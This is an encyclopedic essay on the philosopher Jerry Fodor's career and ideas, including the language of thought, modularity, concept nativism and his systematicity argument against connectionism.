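# Jerry Fodor: career, books and place in cognitive science

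## Columbia, Princeton and the first years at MIT, to 1975

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind and one of the founders of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. He argued that beliefs, desires and other inner states are real causes of behaviour, and that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language. He later argued that computation, as people then understood it, could not explain most thinking. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), the fullest account of his life, the philosopher Georges Rey ranks him as the most important philosopher of psychology of his generation.

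### The behaviourist background

When Fodor was a student, behaviourism dominated American psychology. Behaviourists held that psychology should explain behaviour in terms of stimuli, responses and training, without appealing to inner mental states. B. F. Skinner, the best known of them, extended this approach from laboratory animals to human speech in his book *Verbal Behavior* (1957).

Philosophers had their own version of behaviourism. Gilbert Ryle at Oxford and the followers of the later Wittgenstein tied the meaning of words such as "pain" and "belief" to outward behaviour. On this view, to say that Anna believes it will rain is mostly to say what she is disposed to do, such as take an umbrella. The view appealed to philosophers partly because they wanted to avoid dualism, the doctrine that the mind is a non-physical substance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry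 A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, many thought that anyone who gave up behaviourism would have to accept dualism.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account of speech in a 1959 review. Skinner had assumed that an organism's psychology mirrors its history with its environment. Chomsky thought this left out what the organism itself contributes. His main example was language, since people constantly understand sentences they have never encountered.

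Hilary Putnam, then a philosopher at Princeton, offered a positive account by comparing minds with computers. What a computer does next depends on its input and its internal state, and an engineer can specify that state by its causes and effects, without mentioning wires or valves. Functionalism applies the same idea to minds and defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Worry and wishes are inner states, so a behaviourist could not have accepted this definition. The definition also doesn't specify what a mind is made of, so a human brain and a quite different physical system could both be in pain. For this reason, functionalists refused to identify each type of mental state with a type of brain state.

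### Columbia, Princeton and Oxford

Fodor came to this work from literature. He studied at Columbia with the philosophers Sidney Morgenbesser and Arthur Danto, wrote his senior thesis on Kierkegaard, and received his A.B. in 1956. He mentioned the thesis when he applied to Princeton, which is apparently why he started there with Walter Kaufmann, a scholar of nineteenth-century philosophy. But Putnam supervised his doctoral dissertation, *The Uses of "Use": A Study in the Philosophy of Language* (1960).

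Rey suspects that Morgenbesser and especially Putnam were the teachers who mattered most to Fodor. Fodor took from Putnam both functionalism and realism about science. Putnam held that a good theory describes things that exist, whether or not anyone can observe them, whereas the logical positivists had tended to treat theories as devices for organising observations. The two doctrines fit together, since realism allows a psychologist to posit beliefs, or rules of grammar, to explain what people do and say, just as a physicist may posit electrons to explain a reading on a dial.

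Fodor met Chomsky before he had his doctorate, at a 1958 summer institute that the linguist Zellig Harris ran at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Rey, Chomsky awed him immediately. The next year Fodor took a post at MIT teaching "humanities" to engineers. He spent 1960–61 at Oxford, where he went to lectures by Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour. Iris Fodor, his first wife, recalled that he was particularly interested in Tinbergen's "innate releasing mechanisms", built-in responses that a specific stimulus triggers without training. She thought they suited his growing belief that much of the mind is innate.

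### The case against behaviourism

After returning to MIT, Fodor first criticised philosophers. In a 1965 paper, he and Charles Chihara challenged the Wittgensteinian argument that words for mental states must have a logical connection with behaviour, since otherwise nobody could learn the words or know what anyone else was feeling. They denied that either requires such a connection. Similarly, a doctor can infer an infection from a rash even though "infection" does not mean "rash".

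His first book, *Psychological Explanation* (1968), distinguished mentalism from dualism, which he thought his opponents had confused. Mentalism is the claim that inner mental states exist and cause behaviour. Dualism adds that they are states of something non-physical. A mentalist need not be a dualist, so fear of dualism is no reason to be a behaviourist. Fodor made the point more harshly in 1975, writing that "confusing mentalism with dualism is the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition".

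This removes a motive for behaviourism but does not show that behaviourism is false. As evidence against it, Fodor cited the success of linguists and cognitive psychologists, who were explaining things by inner states that nobody could define in terms of overt behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the 1968 book among the first thorough defences of functionalism. Fodor's version of functionalism also relied on science, because it left empirical psychologists to discover the causal roles that define mental states, rather than settling them by common sense or the dictionary.

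### A theory of meaning with Jerrold Katz

By then Fodor had already helped build a theory of the kind he was defending. Jerrold Katz had been a graduate student with him at Princeton and was now a colleague at MIT. Chomsky had shown how a finite set of rules can generate the infinitely many sentences of a language, and Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, tried to describe a comparable theory of meaning. They started from the fact that almost every sentence anyone utters is new. A speaker has encountered only finitely many sentences but can understand any of an infinite number, so the speaker must know rules that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts.

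Katz and Fodor used a thought experiment to show what grammar leaves unexplained. They imagined an anonymous letter containing a single sentence, sent to some people who speak English and others who do not but have a perfect grammar of English. If the sentence is "The bill is large", the grammar gives it one structure, but English speakers know that it could be about an invoice or a beak. If it continues "but need not be paid", they rule out the beak. They find "The paint is silent" bizarre, although it has the same grammar as "The paint is wet". They can also tell which other sentences paraphrase the one in the letter. Katz and Fodor proposed that a semantic theory should account for these abilities.

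Katz and Fodor argued that a semantic theory should not account for everything that helps people to understand each other. Customers know that a shop advertising alligator shoes sells shoes made of alligator, and that one advertising horse shoes sells shoes for horses, because they know that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. Practically any fact can matter in this way. Katz and Fodor made a party game of it, in which one player supplied a fact and the others had to invent a sentence that the fact disambiguates. A theory that covered such cases would have to contain everything that speakers know about the world, so they limited semantics to knowledge of the language.

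The theory itself has two components, a dictionary and a set of "projection rules" that apply the dictionary to sentences. Each dictionary entry is a branching tree in which every path is one sense of the word. Along a path stand "semantic markers", for the parts of the meaning that recur across the vocabulary, and usually at its end a "distinguisher", for whatever is peculiar to that sense. Their example was "bachelor":

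| Semantic markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|
| (Human), (Male) | has never married |
| (Human), (Male) | young knight serving under another knight's standard |
| (Human) | holds the lowest academic degree |
| (Animal), (Male) | young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season |

The projection rules combine the entries and discard paths that do not fit. "Light" has one branch under (Color) and another under (Weight), so "The stuff is light" is ambiguous, but adding "enough to carry" excludes the colour branch. If the rest of a sentence excludes every path for a word, the sentence has no possible reading, which is why "silent paint" makes no sense. Only markers take part in this sorting. They also connect the meanings of different words. "Bachelor" and "spinster" share a path except that one has (Male) where the other has (Female). Removing those two markers would make all pairs of words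 that differ only in this way synonyms, whereas removing the fur seal detail would eliminate only one sense of "bachelor".

### Quine's holism and Putnam's cats

All this requires a line between what a word means and what people merely believe about the thing. If the entry for "cat" contains the marker (Animal), then "Cats are animals" is analytic, or true by virtue of its meaning, and no discovery could overturn it. The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine denied that anyone could draw this line, because he held that people test their beliefs against experience together and not one by one, a view called confirmation holism. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out that a scientist whose prediction fails need not give up the hypothesis, since the apparatus may be faulty or a background assumption wrong. Quine extended the point to every belief, including beliefs about logic, arithmetic and the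 meanings of words. Given enough evidence from elsewhere, people might have to give up any of them, so what seems true by virtue of meaning may only be a belief that people hold very stubbornly.

Putnam had published the best-known illustration in 1962, the year before Katz and Fodor's paper came out. In it, cats turn out to be robots from Mars, and people discover that cats are not animals. If this discovery is possible, "Cats are animals" was never true by meaning alone, and (Animal) does not belong in the dictionary entry. A defender of the entry can answer that people who talked this way would have changed what they meant by "cat". But the defender then needs a test for telling a change of meaning from a change of belief, which Quine had already asked for.

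Fodor came to think that nobody could supply one, and he abandoned the theory. In 1970, during a bitter dispute among linguists over how far meaning shapes syntax, he argued against even a definition as plausible as "cause to die" for "kill". Katz continued to argue that meanings decompose in every phase of his career, as Begley shows in *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*. Katz insisted that a theory of meaning has to account for the facts that common sense recognises as semantic, and that a theory that ignores them is not about meaning at all. His argument has some force. The robot cats are a problem for one particular marker, but silent paint still sounds odd in a way that an ordinary falsehood about paint does not, and anyone who abandons the markers has to explain that oddness some other way.

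Fodor's alliance with Quine was curious, since Quine was one of the behaviourists Fodor spent these years attacking. Fodor remarked much later that he often felt he was just saying "what Quine would have said but for his empiricism". Rey traces a surprising number of Fodor's later doctrines to confirmation holism.

### Clicks, verbs and definitions

From the mid-1960s Fodor also ran experiments, mostly with the psychologists Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett. *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (Fodor and Bever, 1965) tested whether listeners divide speech, which reaches the ear as more or less continuous sound, in the same places as linguists, who divide it into phrases and clauses. Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent had reported in 1960 that people are bad at saying where in a recorded sentence they heard a short burst of noise, a "click". Fodor and Bever used these errors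 to test the question, and found that the reported positions of clicks seem to drift towards the nearest major syntactic boundary.

Fodor, Bever and Garrett described the design in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition* (1968), a report to the US Air Force. The experimenters made nine copies of each of thirty sentences, each with the click in a different place: one at the main break and four on each side of it, at increasing distances. In a sentence like "The men who whistled were happy", the main break comes after "whistled". Thirty-six people heard the sentence in one ear and the click in the other, wrote the sentence down, and marked where the click had been. They misplaced the click 80 percent of the time, and 66 percent of the errors were towards the break. This tendency held for every sentence and every listener. Clicks at the break were easier to place correctly.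 Fodor and Bever concluded that listeners treat a phrase as a unit and protect it from interruption.

Two findings counted against the idea that the listeners had just forgotten where the click was or had not been paying attention. Their confidence in an answer did not predict whether it was right, and in a related study by Garrett, random strings of words, which are harder to remember, produced smaller errors than sentences did. A more serious worry was that speakers mark boundaries with pauses and intonation, so the listeners might have been following the sound and not the syntax. Pauses could not fully explain the drift, because it appeared even at boundaries with no drop in the sound. To control for intonation, Garrett, Bever and Fodor spliced tape in 1966 so that the same recorded words followed different openings. "Hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" has its main break after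 "Anna" if the sentence begins with "Your", and before "Anna" if it begins with something like "In her". The results again supported a pull towards the syntactic break. The pull was moderate, and a third of the errors in the original experiment did not go the predicted way. Psychologists argued for years about whether the unit was the surface phrase or an underlying clause.

A bolder hypothesis was that listeners apply the grammarian's rules as they listen. The derivational theory of complexity therefore predicted that a sentence would be harder to understand if its derivation took more rules. Early experiments by George Miller and colleagues seemed to support this. People took longer to match a sentence with its counterpart when more grammatical changes separated the two. Fodor and colleagues reviewed this work, added their own experiments, and rejected the theory. They thought that the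 choice of verb mattered more. In one test they played sentences through noise, in pairs that differed only in the verb. "Detained" takes a plain object, but "doubted" can also introduce a clause, which gives the listener more possibilities to consider. Listeners caught fewer of the words that followed verbs like "doubted", though only in eleven of the eighteen pairs. The experimenters attributed five of the seven exceptions to verbs that were much more common than their partners.

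Fodor then tried similar reasoning on the dictionary that he and Katz had designed. He worked with Garrett and with his wife, Janet Dean Fodor, a psycholinguist who had come to MIT to study with Chomsky. If people understand "bachelor" by translating it into "man who has never married", the translation ought to take time, but response times showed no sign of it. The three published the result in 1975 as *The Psychological Unreality of Semantic Representations*, a title that reversed that of the 1965 paper. The result is not conclusive evidence against Katz, because definitions could be part of what speakers know about their language without being used in listening. Katz and Fodor had themselves pointed out in 1963 that describing this knowledge does not explain how speakers use it from moment to moment.

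Rey writes that this research was widely discussed but that "neither result has remained influential", because the gap between what speakers know and what they do in real time now looks much wider than Fodor and his colleagues believed. Rey says this after describing the clicks, the definitions and the derivational theory together, without specifying which two results are meant, and adds that some Chomskyans have begun to reconsider a descendant of the derivational theory. The basic click procedure is still in use. Tabachnick, Marušič and Žaucer (2026), in *Slovenian clitics prefer to cliticize to the right*, asked listeners where in a sentence they had heard a beep, to find out which neighbouring word certain small dependent words attach to.

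Fodor, Bever and Garrett published a textbook, *The Psychology of Language*, in 1974. In February of that year Rey was a graduate student at Harvard, where one of Quine's colleagues had warned the new students against the kind of mentalism that Chomsky and Fodor practised. Rey went to MIT one evening anyway and found Fodor teaching a seminar, using results from psycholinguistics to refute Wittgenstein's and Quine's claims one by one. The class was reading the manuscript of *The Language of Thought*.

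## The Language of Thought and The Modularity of Mind, 1975–1986

At MIT Fodor came to hold posts in psychology and in what became the department of linguistics and philosophy. He also taught with Chomsky, who later recalled an endless flow of new ideas, some "so outrageous that they couldn't possibly be true", though some of those turned out to be true. Rutgers University's *Jerry Fodor launched a golden age at philosophy department* (2019) describes the memorial session for which Chomsky wrote this. At the same session the psychologist Susan Carey remembered Fodor's lunchtime gatherings in a room off MIT's main cafeteria, where staff and graduate students from linguistics, philosophy and psychology dropped in to argue and gossip with him. Carey called it "a little salon" and thought nobody had done more than Fodor to connect the three fields.

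### An inner language

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of the time all assumed inner representations, and that anyone who accepts a theory should accept what it assumes. His epigraph was Lyndon Johnson's line about being "the only President you've got", which he chose because he thought computational psychology had no serious rival.

Fodor argued that deciding, perceiving and learning all require representations, and his slogan was "no computation without representation". Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella compares getting wet with carrying a useless umbrella all day. At most one of these things will happen, so the person must be comparing representations of them. In perception, a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same pattern of light on the retina, and the visual system has to settle on one. The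 nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz called this an unconscious inference. Inferences need premises, and Fodor took the premises to be representations too. He understood learning as forming and testing hypotheses, which also requires some way of representing them.

Fodor proposed that these representations are sentences in an inner language, Mentalese, whose words combine by rules as English words do. Fodor's reason was that, although representations could in principle be pictures or maps, it is hard to see what picture could express the "if" or "not" in the belief that the concert will be cancelled if the tenor does not sing. Sentences express both easily. He allowed that mental images exist alongside Mentalese. Mentalese need not resemble any spoken language, and Rey thinks that birds, bees and even ants very likely have some version of it. An inner language would also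 explain systematicity, which Fodor later used against connectionism.

In Fodor's theory, a person believes that *p* if and only if they stand in a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence that means that *p*. Philosophers often describe this relation as having the sentence in one's "belief box". Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. Her belief box contains a sentence about where the juice is, her desire box contains one about drinking it, and together the two sentences cause her to walk. Following functionalism, Fodor distinguished believing from desiring by how the sentence functions in the mind, not by where it is in the brain.

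It remained to explain how one thought leads to another that makes sense in the light of it. Physical processes respond to physical properties, and meaning does not seem to be one. Fodor found an answer in logic and in Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. Logicians can state rules of inference entirely in terms of the shapes of symbols, and a machine can follow such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* has a simple example:

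1. Whales are mammals.
2. Moby Dick is a whale.
3. So Moby Dick is a mammal.

A mechanism in the head could get from the first two sentences to the third as follows. It finds a sentence of the form "Fs are Gs" and another of the form "*a* is an F", and checks that the symbol in the F position has the same shape in both. It then writes "*a* is a G" and adds this to the belief box. The mechanism needs no information about whales, and the same steps would work for sonnets and poems. Yet logicians chose this rule because it guarantees that if the first two sentences are true, the third is too. The process acts on the form of the sentences but gives results that fit their meaning, and it does not need a little person in the head to read them.

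The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a well-known objection in a 1977 review. A chess programmer had told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program corresponded to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the many other things the program did represent. Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to be different.

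In reply, Fodor distinguished the sentences in the head from the rules that operate on them. The chess program represents positions on the board, but it never consults a rule about queens, so his hypothesis does not require it to contain one. Similarly, most people follow rules of logic they have never formulated. Fodor also set aside beliefs that people hold but have never considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. His hypothesis requires a sentence only for a belief that helps cause a thought or an action.

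The reply works, but it narrows the hypothesis. "Anna thinks people are out to get her" may, like the programmer's remark, be a good description even if no particular sentence in her mind expresses that belief. Psychologists would have to find out which everyday beliefs are of this kind. Michael Rescorla, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in October 2023, accepts Fodor's distinction and describes the wider debate about Mentalese as still active. Many cognitive scientists now think that the mind uses several formats, such as sentences for some tasks and maps or pictures for others. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum have updated Fodor's original argument, which was based on the practice of cognitive science.

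### Why psychology need not reduce to physics

If quite different physical systems can share a mental state, psychology may have laws that physicists could never state. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued for this conclusion, and he argued for it again in the first chapter of the 1975 book. Many philosophers of science expected every true theory in psychology, economics or biology to reduce to physics eventually. Fodor gave this an exact sense. Suppose that one of these "special sciences" has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. Reducing it to physics takes three further laws:

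- a "bridge law" that pairs S₁ with a physical kind, P₁
- a bridge law that pairs S₂ with a physical kind, P₂
- a law of physics that P₁ events bring about P₂ events

Fodor's main example from economics was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges. Every exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signed cheque. The only physical description that covers them all is a long list joined by "or", and such a list is not a kind that appears in the laws of physics. Fodor illustrated the point with two genuine laws, that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. Nobody would say that joining them gives a third law, that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. He expected psychology to be like economics, because the same kind of mental state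 might occur in different nervous systems, and perhaps in computers.

Fodor still accepted "token physicalism", the claim that every mental event is a physical event, so he was not a dualist. He denied only that each kind of mental event matches a kind of physical event. His account also explains why psychological laws have exceptions even if the basic laws of physics have none. Among the many physical states that can count as S₁, a few may not lead to anything that counts as S₂.

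Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticised the argument and showed that one of its premises implies a form of reductionism. How much this damages Fodor's position depends on what reduction is for. Fodor agreed that scientists should look for the physical mechanisms behind psychological laws, and thought this was the real point of reduction. But he rejected the demand that psychologists sort events into the same kinds as physicists.

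### Methodological solipsism

Fodor next argued that psychologists should also set aside the world outside the thinker. He did so in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Solipsism is the doctrine that only one's own mind exists. Fodor did not believe it, but he thought psychologists should describe mental processes in a way that would hold even if it were true. Under what he called the "formality condition", these processes respond only to the form of representations, so they have no access to whether the representations are true or what they refer to.

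Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that simulated moving blocks around on request. It could report where the blocks were, recall where they had been, and plan how to rearrange them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor described it as a computer "which dreams that it's a robot". All the program's "beliefs" were false, and this made no difference to how it worked.

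What people do depends on how they represent things. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but anyone who predicted his behaviour from the description "he wants to marry his mother" would get it wrong. He courted her because he thought of her as Jocasta, and he behaved very differently once he came to think of her as his mother.

Fodor accepted that a second kind of psychology, a "naturalistic" one that studies how thoughts connect with the things they are about, was possible in principle, but he used an example of Putnam's to argue that nobody could carry it out. Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth, with an exact double of everyone in Boston, except that the liquid people there call "water" is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. The doubles' brains match the Bostonians' brains, yet in Putnam's view the doubles never think about water. Putnam meant this to count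 against a psychology that looks only inside the head, but Fodor used it against naturalistic psychology. He argued that a psychologist would need chemistry to say what a thought about water is about, and the whole of science to do the same for every thought, so naturalistic psychology would have to wait until the other sciences were finished.

In *States' rights*, Fodor's MIT colleagues Block and Bromberger replied that his conception of mental processes needed closer attention, which might weaken two corollaries of his thesis. Other philosophers worried that he had left meaning no causal role. Someone who intends to go to the grocery store walks there rather than to the post office because the intention is about the grocery store. If only the form of a thought has causal effects, this explanation seems wrong, but Fodor insisted that it is right. He held that the laws of psychology concern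 what thoughts are about, and that form is only the mechanism by which the laws operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers find his later attempts to reconcile these two claims problematic, and that some now argue that computation can itself be sensitive to meaning.

### Innate concepts and the debate with Piaget

Fodor's most disputed claim of these years was that almost all concepts are innate. His argument started from language learning. In his view, a child learns the word "cat" by guessing that it refers to cats and testing the guess. To make the guess, the child needs a Mentalese word for cats. If children learned Mentalese in the same way, they would need a further language to learn it in, and so on without end. Fodor concluded that nobody learns Mentalese.

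He applied the same reasoning to concepts. To learn a concept that covers whatever is green or triangular, someone would have to confirm the hypothesis that it covers things that are green or triangular. But a person who can entertain this hypothesis can already think of things as green or triangular, and so already has the concept.

If people build new concepts from old ones, only the basic concepts have to be innate. A child who could already think about men and marriage, for example, could put together the concept of a bachelor. According to Cain's *Pinker on Extreme Nativism*, Fodor was tempted by this view in 1975 but thought it hopeless by 1981, because hardly any everyday words have definitions. Philosophers and linguists kept proposing definitions, and their colleagues kept finding counterexamples. "Bachelor", which Fodor and Katz had used to show how their dictionary worked, turned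 out to be untypical. If most concepts have no parts, nobody can assemble them, and experience can only trigger them, much as a stimulus triggers one of the innate responses Tinbergen described.

Fodor thought people acquire the concept of a carburettor only after suitable experiences, so he was not claiming that babies think about carburettors. But he denied that people learn the concept. In his view, experience causes people to have a concept, rather than giving them evidence to confirm a hypothesis.

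In October 1975 he and Chomsky debated these questions with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct increasingly powerful ways of thinking in stages. *Fodor and the Innateness of All (Basic) Concepts* recounts Fodor's objection that Piaget had not explained where children get the concepts in the hypotheses they test. A child at one stage can form hypotheses only from the concepts available at that stage, so testing them cannot supply the richer concepts of the next.

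This was awkward for developmental psychologists. Russell (2017), in *Jerry Fodor 1935-2017*, admits that many of them, himself included, had assumed that children could pull themselves up in this way, or could get a new concept just by learning a word. Peter Bryant was an exception. Some behaviourists had claimed that older children understood relations such as size because they had learned the word "bigger". Bryant pointed out that this did not explain how they had learned the word, and Fodor credited him in the book. Russell hated Fodor's theory until the mid-1980s, when a colleague told him that Fodor was "an interesting pest".

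Most people found the conclusion incredible, since it is hard to see how humans could be born with the makings of a concept of carburettors. Fodor was uneasy about it too. The philosopher Michael Devitt once checked his understanding of the part about triggering with Fodor. According to Rey, Fodor confirmed that it was correct, paused, and asked, "It's still pretty implausible, isn't it?" But he did not think that implausibility refuted an argument. Dennett summed up Fodor's attitude to critics as "You don't like it? Then show what's wrong with it." To do that here, critics had to supply the missing definitions or describe some other way of learning a concept.

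Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, observe that Fodor's view has had few supporters, but that critics have struggled to say exactly where his argument fails. Sterelny gives the most promising reply in *Fodor's nativism*. He agrees with Fodor that people do not usually get concepts by confirming definitions, but denies that experience merely triggers them. A trigger could in principle be anything, whereas people usually get the concept of a carburettor from carburettors or from someone's explanation of them, and they have to make sense of what they see or hear. Carey later argued from her experiments with children that they reach new concepts by induction and analogy. Fodor and Rey objected that her account assumes the concepts it is supposed to explain, and Carey has replied. The dispute is still open, partly because the two sides disagree about what counts as learning.

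### Modules

In 1975 Fodor had treated perception as a kind of inference, but in *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) he argued that it is very different from thinking. "New Look" psychologists, such as Jerome Bruner, stressed how much the two have in common. Because people perceive more than their senses deliver, the mind must add information of its own, and these psychologists concluded that what people see depends on what they know and want. Fodor (1985) replied in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* that perception must use some background information but need not be able to use everything the person knows.

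Fodor explained the difference with the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even though you are certain the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex cannot use that knowledge. He thought that perception, although it involves inference, is similarly closed off from what you know.

The Müller-Lyer illusion was Fodor's main evidence. Two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends, which spread outwards on one line and fold back like arrowheads on the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to people who have measured both lines and want to see them as equal. Their knowledge of the true lengths does not reach whatever part of the mind produces the appearance. Fodor called this informational encapsulation and thought it had an obvious benefit, since animals that saw what they expected or hoped to see would soon die.

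A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and current input from the senses, but it cannot use at least some of what the person knows. Fodor thought that understanding speech works like this. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, he describes a system that works out what kind of sentence a speaker intended from the sound and a stored grammar, "and nothing else". The system also runs whether or not the listener wants it to, since nobody can hear their own language as just noise.

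Encapsulation was the essential feature, but Fodor expected others to accompany it. He thought that central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, differ from modules in almost every respect:

| | Modules | Central systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | very fast | slow |
| Control | automatic | largely voluntary |
| Subject matter | one domain, such as speech or colour | any domain |
| Information available | own database and current input | anything the person knows |
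| Depth of processing | superficial | deep |
| Basis in the brain | specific mechanisms | diffuse |

Modules also tend to be largely innate and to break down in characteristic ways. Brain damage can impair speech or object recognition while leaving other abilities intact. Fodor credited the general idea to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, who was right about separate faculties, although they can't be found by feeling the skull.

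Fodor distinguished modules from what Chomsky called "mental organs". Chomsky's innate language organ was chiefly a body of information about what human languages can be like, while Fodor's modules were mechanisms. Fodor illustrated the difference with George Miller's finding that people can repeat back only about seven unrelated items after hearing them once. He wrote that it is as if there were a box in the head and things fell out when it was full. Nobody would explain the limit by saying that people know a rule telling them to forget the eighth item.

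Fodor was pessimistic about explaining central systems. He compared their work to scientific discovery, where evidence from any field may turn out to matter, and said that nobody understood either. His "First Law of the Non-Existence of the Cognitive Sciences" was that the less modular a system is, the less anyone understands it. He already suspected that central systems might be impossible to explain computationally.

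In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on *The Modularity of Mind*, the psychologist John Morton disagreed profoundly with Fodor about what central systems are like and whether anyone can study them. He also pointed to theories that blur the line between perception and other processes, such as Larry Jacoby's theory that people perceive things by retrieving memories of whole past episodes. If Jacoby is right, general experience feeds directly into perception, and it is hard to say what is encapsulated. The Müller-Lyer illusion cannot settle this, because it shows only that one particular belief does not affect how the lines look. Fodor concluded from such illusions only that "less than all" of what people know affects what they see.

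Psychologists still disagree about how sealed off perception is from the rest of the mind. They have reported hundreds of cases in which beliefs, wishes or burdens seemed to change what people saw. In one, people wearing heavy backpacks judged a hill to be steeper. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that none of the reports was convincing. The backpack effect, for example, disappeared when experimenters gave people an unrelated reason for wearing the backpack, which suggests that the original participants had guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly. Many of the psychologists who commented on the paper disagreed. Looking back in 2017, Russell thought that Fodor's picture of sealed-off input systems had come to look "rather quaint", but that it had been just what psychology needed at the time.

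## CUNY and Rutgers: the work with Pylyshyn and Lepore, 1986–2017

In 1986 Fodor left MIT for the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). Young philosophers from Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey, began travelling to his seminars, and a group led by Ernest Lepore and Brian McLaughlin persuaded him to join them at Rutgers. Edward Bloustein, the president of Rutgers, and Peter Klein, a senior philosopher, supported hiring him to build up the department. "He came in and everything changed," Lepore told Rutgers University in 2019. The department started hiring well-known philosophers and soon ranked among the best. Lepore recalled that Fodor could be rough in debate but blushed if anyone praised one of his papers.

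Sources disagree about when Fodor joined Rutgers and when he retired. The university's obituary, *Among the late 20th and early 21st centuries' "Most Important Philosophers of Mind"*, gives 1988 for his arrival, but the philosophy department's page, *Jerry Fodor*, gives 1987. The later year is more likely, because Rey also gives 1988 and lists Fodor as a full professor at CUNY until then. (He continued to teach at CUNY as an adjunct until 1994.) The obituary gives 2012 for his retirement, and Rey gives 2016. Rutgers would normally be a reliable source for the retirement date, but its inconsistency about his arrival makes it less so.

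The obituary also credits Fodor with founding the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science. Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist who had trained in engineering physics, gives a different account on his staff page, Rutgers University's *Zenon Pylyshyn*. He writes that he joined Rutgers in 1991, established the center at the request of the provost and a dean, and directed it until 1997. Crestwood's *Obituary of Zenon Walter Pylyshyn* (2022), a funeral home notice, dates his arrival to 1994. Pylyshyn was probably the founder, since his account is the most specific and the only first-hand one, though Fodor's presence helped attract people to the center.

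### The argument against connectionism

Fodor and Pylyshyn had worked together for years before either moved to Rutgers. *The Modularity of Mind* developed an idea that Pylyshyn had sketched, and in 1981 the two published a criticism of James Gibson's theory of perception. Their best-known target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit responds to the sum of the activity reaching it, and the network learns by changing the weights. By the mid-1980s such networks could recognise patterns and behave as if they followed rules, and many people expected connectionism to replace the view that thinking is classical computation over a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that it could not.

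Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that the mind has representations. Connectionists routinely label a unit, or a group of units, with what its activity stands for. The two sides disagreed about whether representations have parts, as sentences do. Evidence that the brain is a network of neurons would not settle this, because an engineer can also build a classical computer out of a network. The dispute was about how the mind works at the level where its states represent things.

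Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred an argument against connectionism that did not depend on Chomsky's point that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. That point would have favoured Turing machines over networks. A Turing machine can handle longer sentences if someone gives it more tape, without any change to its program, whereas adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network itself. But the leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, denied that people have this unlimited capacity, and pointed to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people cope very well with sentences like the one about the house that Jack built, however long it gets.

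This was the argument from systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Nobody who speaks English can say that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. (Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote "the girl"; later writers have mostly preferred Mary.) Vocabulary is different, since a child can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". The explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who knows this much grammar gets both sentences together. Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same reasoning to thought:

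1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the representations behind the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Representations with parts that the mind can rearrange make up a language of thought.
4. Connectionist networks, as such, do not have representations of this kind.
5. So the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network.

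A connectionist might try to supply the parts by having one unit for John as the lover and another for Mary as the loved. But John as the loved would then need a separate unit, which would have no more in common with the unit for John as the lover than with a unit for "has a handle". A network could therefore have the units for "John loves Mary" and lack those for "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too. They doubted that anyone would find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but couldn't learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical question, and they were willing to bet on the answer but gave no data.

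In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) present connectionists with a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they do not have an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it with processes that respond to the parts of representations, their network is at best the machinery on which a language of thought runs.

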